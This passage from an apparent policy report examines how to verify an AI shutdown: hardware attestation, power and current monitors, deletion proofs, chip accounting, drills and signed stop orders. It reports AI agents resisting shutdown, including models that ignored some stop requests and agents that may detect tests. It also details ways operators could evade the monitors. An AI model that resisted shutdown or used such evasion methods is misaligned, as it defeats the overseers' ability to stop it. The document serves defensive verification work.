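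Physical attacks are the most serious weakness here. *Crypto x AI* explains that this kind of hardware protects against software attacks, so customers still have to trust the cloud provider to guard the machines. That trust is harder to justify in a shutdown check than in an ordinary cloud contract, because the company under suspicion may own the building. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two practical attacks, disclosed in 2025, in which someone with physical access to a machine extracts secrets from its protected memory. An attacker who obtained a signing key this way could forge reports. *TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for robust hardware fixes.

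The verifier also has to trust NVIDIA, because most of the system is closed. Gu and colleagues had to work out how it operates by reading patents and intercepting traffic between the software and the chip. A foreign government might well refuse to rely on the system.

The same technology can make a hidden model harder to find. It encrypts a customer's weights, prompts and answers to keep them secret from the cloud provider, and it would do the same for a thief running stolen weights.

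### Measuring a data centre's power and traffic

A verifier can avoid trusting the chip by measuring it from outside. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation a power meter could not rule out if the operator tried to deceive it. On an NVIDIA A100 chip, the worst case was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. The researchers also built a working deception that hid 0.41 of a machine's capacity. Further restrictions lowered the worst case to 0.059, but one relies on observing the chip's clock speed, which no verifier can yet do.

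In those cases, the machine is doing declared work that helps to hide the rest. A stopped model should be easier to check, because an idle machine has "capacity but almost no cover". With no declared work, their formula reduces to:

hidden share = uncertainty in idle power / (energy per hidden operation × full operations per second)

The chip's idle power is uncertain by 41.2 watts, which leaves room for hidden computation. The lowest-energy operations take 0.51 picojoules each, so about 26% of the chip's capacity of 312 trillion operations per second could be in use without being detected. But those operations only multiply zeros. At the 2.53 picojoules per operation that Kimpson and colleagues measured for parts of a real language model, the share falls to about 5%.

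That still leaves room for 16 trillion operations per second. Qwen3.6-27B needs roughly 54 billion for each token it produces, so the meter alone couldn't rule out that a supposedly idle chip was generating text. The real gap is probably smaller, because part of the uncertainty comes from a brief rise in power after heavy work, which a verifier could recognise by watching for longer.

An order to switch off the servers for the first few days would be far easier to check than an order to leave them idle, because the idle A100 drew at least 63 watts and an unplugged one draws nothing. Even a crude meter can detect that difference. The developer would need to be able to move its other work elsewhere.

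If the machines have to stay on for other customers, the verifier needs to know what they are running. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The measurement needs no help from the operator, but at this accuracy a verifier that checked 1,000 chips once each would still get about 30 wrong.

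More importantly, the method identifies the kind of work being done but not which model is running. A developer could hide a forbidden model among permitted ones, since running any of them would look like inference. The evasion tests covered training disguised as inference, and the disguise reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. Someone who only wants occasional answers from a hidden model might accept a similar slowdown.

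*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector tested on one H200 GPU. The detector learned only what the supply current looks like during declared work, including idling, and flagged anything else. It caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The experiment used one small model and tested detection of hidden training, so it doesn't show how well the detector would catch inference on a chip that is supposed to be idle.

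An operator can also defeat this detector by running undeclared work while the verifier records the declared work. After 18 windows of training were added to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor raised no alarm for one form of training. Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the recording and then test the monitor with work it should flag. In a shutdown check, the verifier could have the stopped model run for a minute and see whether the monitor raises an alarm.

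*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six layers of verification. It proposes using the chips' own security features, sensors such as power meters, and network taps, which would intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with what the operator has declared. A large model spread over many chips produces a lot of this traffic, but a model that fits on one chip may produce none, and staff inside the building could use it without sending anything outside.

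The other three layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but they expect operators could get around the technical layers until research advances substantially.

An on-site inspection gives the best evidence that a particular machine is off, because the inspector can unplug it and seal the plug. Inspecting a random sample of machines is likely to detect the model only if many are still running it. If 500 of 10,000 servers are running it, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only eight are running it, the chance is about 5%. To rule out a single hidden server, the inspectors would have to check the whole building or cut its power.

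### Copies nobody has declared

Proof of deletion covers only the places that were checked, so it can't show that no copy is running elsewhere. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, deletes an entry from each of its stores, searches them again and issues a signed receipt. The receipt doesn't cover backups or copies on other computers.

*ZK-APEX* (2025) lets a model's provider check, by cryptographic proof and without seeing the weights, that someone has removed the influence of certain data from their copy of the model. The proof can't ensure that the earlier version is gone from the device, so *ZK-APEX* suggests adding hardware-assisted erasure. It wasn't meant to prove that a developer has deleted a model, but a proof of that would face the same difficulty. Copying a file doesn't change the original, so examining the original can't reveal how many copies exist.

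A developer could prepare for a shutdown by storing the weights only in encrypted form and giving the key only to attested machines. Destroying the key would then make every encrypted copy useless, including forgotten backups. This fails if anyone has obtained a decrypted copy.

Destroying the key could also become illegal. H.R. 9917, now before the US House of Representatives, would require a company to preserve the weights after a shutdown order. Investigators may also need the weights to find out what went wrong. Dividing the key among the company, the verifier and a court seems better, because they could recover the model together but none of them could run it alone.

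Chip accounting checks which chips could be running a model, which avoids a search for the model's files. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a data centre that keeps a register of its chips' work. A verifier checks the register, perhaps by re-running some of the work in a facility that both sides trust. The data centre then argues that the chip-hours not accounted for are too few for a violation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes signed receipts for each job, which an operator could combine to show what its chips have not done.

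These methods are better suited to verifying limits on large training runs than to verifying a shutdown. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for uses of thousands of chips over several months. If a data centre with 10,000 chips accounts for 99.9% of its chip time, the remaining 0.1% equals ten chips running around the clock. Ten chips couldn't train a frontier model in any reasonable time, but they could run many that are already trained. To rule out even one eight-chip server, the data centre would have to account for more than 99.92% of its chip time.

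The accounts also cover only chips that somebody has listed. Manufacturers' sales records could provide a fairly good list of expensive data-centre chips, as long as buyers report resales. The records would be much less useful for gaming computers and household devices, which can run small models.

People may be more likely than sensors to reveal a hidden server. If 20 employees know about it and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it within a year, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. With three employees, the chance is 14%. A model that has copied itself may have no human accomplices who could report it.

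*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, including search warrants and whistleblowers, and notes that some are not yet ready to use. A warrant would help most when a tip names a building. Without a tip, a verifier can usually say only that it found no copy of the model on the machines it checked.

### A shutdown drill for the purchasing agent

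The verifier can check whether the purchasing agent's effects have ended by running a drill, which also tests the rest of the shutdown.

The company agrees that the verifier may order one stop within the next three months, but only one executive knows the date. As harmless unfinished work, the verifier sets up a one-cent payment due two hours after the order and a provisional freight booking that the site has agreed to cancel. It also starts a third sub-agent without telling the staff who will carry out the stop. At 2:00 a.m. on a Sunday, it sends the order through the same channel as a real one. The results below are invented.

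| What the verifier measures | Where the evidence comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time until inference ends | The developer's log of requests from the agent's account | 9 minutes |
| Time until the last outside action | Records at the bank, marketplace, mail provider and freight site | 2 hours, when the bank sends the one-cent payment |
| Share of sub-agents stopped | The operator's list, plus the sub-agent the verifier added | 2 of 3 |
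| Restart without authority | Attempts to use old tokens and restart the cloud machine, and a watch until Monday noon | The Monday script orders packaging |

The company's dashboard would show that the agent stopped within nine minutes, but the drill failed on the other three measures. The verifier should start timing when it sends the order, not when somebody reads it, because one of the most likely ways for a stop to fail is that nobody sees the order until morning.

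Lu adds that the verifier should run its checks after an urgent stop so that they don't delay it. The agent and the shutdown software must not be able to change the verifier's records. Before a restart, someone should check the configuration and review any saved instructions or memory the agent will use again.

The drill will interrupt real work. If a service has to continue, Lu recommends that a trusted replacement take over before the stop, but arranging one could reveal the drill's date. The company should start with an agent it can do without for a night.

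### What successful drills prove

Suppose the agent passes 30 drills out of 30. If each drill has the same chance *p* of failing and the drills are independent, the chance of 30 passes is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The company can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, only that its stop fails less than about 10% of the time.

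| Drills | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

With no failures, dividing three by the number of drills gives nearly the same answer. Other methods can make a perfect record look more certain than it is. Biyani and colleagues found no failures to comply by Grok 4.6 on one set of coding tasks, and their 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to 0%. They calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling their results, which can never produce a failure if the results contain none.

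The limit also applies to response times. If the slowest of 30 stops took 20 minutes, the verifier can be 95% confident only that about nine in ten future stops would finish within 20 minutes.

At one drill a week, 300 drills would take nearly six years. The company would change the agent many times in that time, and as with a plant's proof tests, earlier results may not apply to the changed system. The company could automate smaller tests, such as trying a cancelled token every night, and reach 300 in under a year. But those tests would all miss many of the same problems, such as an agent account that nobody had listed. A few full drills a year, at different hours and with different staff, would probably reveal more than hundreds of repetitions of one test.

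### Why a real emergency may go worse

A drill tests a shutdown under conditions the verifier has chosen, usually with an agent that isn't resisting. Lu warns that a capable agent may recognise a test or notice the monitoring and change its behaviour. She proposes a monitor that records the agent's actions through a one-way channel. This gives the agent fewer clues, but she accepts that it may still notice the monitoring.

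A change of model since the last drill could also matter. In Biyani and colleagues' coding tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to comply with 3.6% of stop requests, while Grok 4.6 always complied.

Other companies may also respond more slowly in an emergency than in a drill. A bank, for example, receives one request to block an agent during a drill, but might receive thousands within an hour if a popular model went wrong.

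Suppose the stop fails 1% of the time in ordinary faults but 50% of the time when an attacker controls the operator's cloud account. If an attacker has that control in one emergency in five, the stop fails in about 11% of emergencies. Passing 300 drills of ordinary faults would be good evidence for the 1% rate, but it wouldn't show how often the stop fails during an attack. The verifier should therefore run some drills in which the usual stop channel is blocked or someone uses the agent's credentials to interfere with the stop. These drills should use a test copy of the system with fake accounts.

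### Checking without exposing trade secrets

Developers have good reason to worry about what these checks reveal. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals to recover a model's design and weights, and other work that reconstructed users' text. A competitor could learn much more from a probe than whether a chip is running a model, which is all the verifier needs it for. The verifier's computers would also become a target for thieves.

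Collecting less detail should reduce this risk. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their sampling rate 256-fold, the detector performed almost as well. A verifier could therefore discard most of the signal before storing it, though someone would have to test whether the rest still reveals secrets. Attestation can similarly use a fingerprint of the weights instead of the weights.

The conflict is milder for a shutdown than for other kinds of verification. A verifier can confirm that a server is off without learning how the model works, whereas checking a training run requires learning something about the training. The conflict is harder to resolve when a data centre keeps running other work or when the verifier has to search for copies of the model, because the verifier then needs records about customers and projects unrelated to the shutdown order.

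Trade secrets are a better reason to limit what the verifier takes away than to limit which records it may examine. It could inspect the server records on the developer's premises and keep only its findings and the evidence behind them. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence that a stop must be based on. Without that right, a company could call the most revealing records trade secrets and leave the verifier with an incomplete list.

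### Protecting the stop channel

Attackers might fake a stop order, as Marlin warned. They might also block a genuine one so that a harmful agent can continue, or record an old one and send it again.

Each signed order should name the system it covers and include a single-use number and an expiry time, so that the operator can reject forged, repeated and outdated orders. A signature doesn't help if someone steals the signing key or blocks the message. Short-lived permissions deal with blocking, because the agent loses access when nobody renews them.

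Requiring two of three people to approve an order reduces the danger of a stolen key. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief obtains at least two is about 0.03%. If each person has a 10% chance of being unreachable on a Sunday night, the company can't get two approvals about 2.8% of the time. Relying on one person would raise these chances to 1% and 10%. Requiring all three would reduce the risk of theft further, but at least one of them would be unreachable 27% of the time. These benefits shrink if all three keep their keys on the same computer system.

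Equipment that only checks whether a model has stopped doesn't need the power to stop it. A current probe clamped around a cable can't switch off the chip, so an attacker who takes over the probe can falsify its readings but can't cause an outage. Chip licences combine checking with control, and Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules.

Unannounced drills can test this protection too. In some, the verifier should send an order with an invalid signature and see whether staff reject it. In others, it should send a genuine order at an inconvenient hour and see whether staff follow it, because staff who have learned to distrust every unexpected order may ignore a genuine one.
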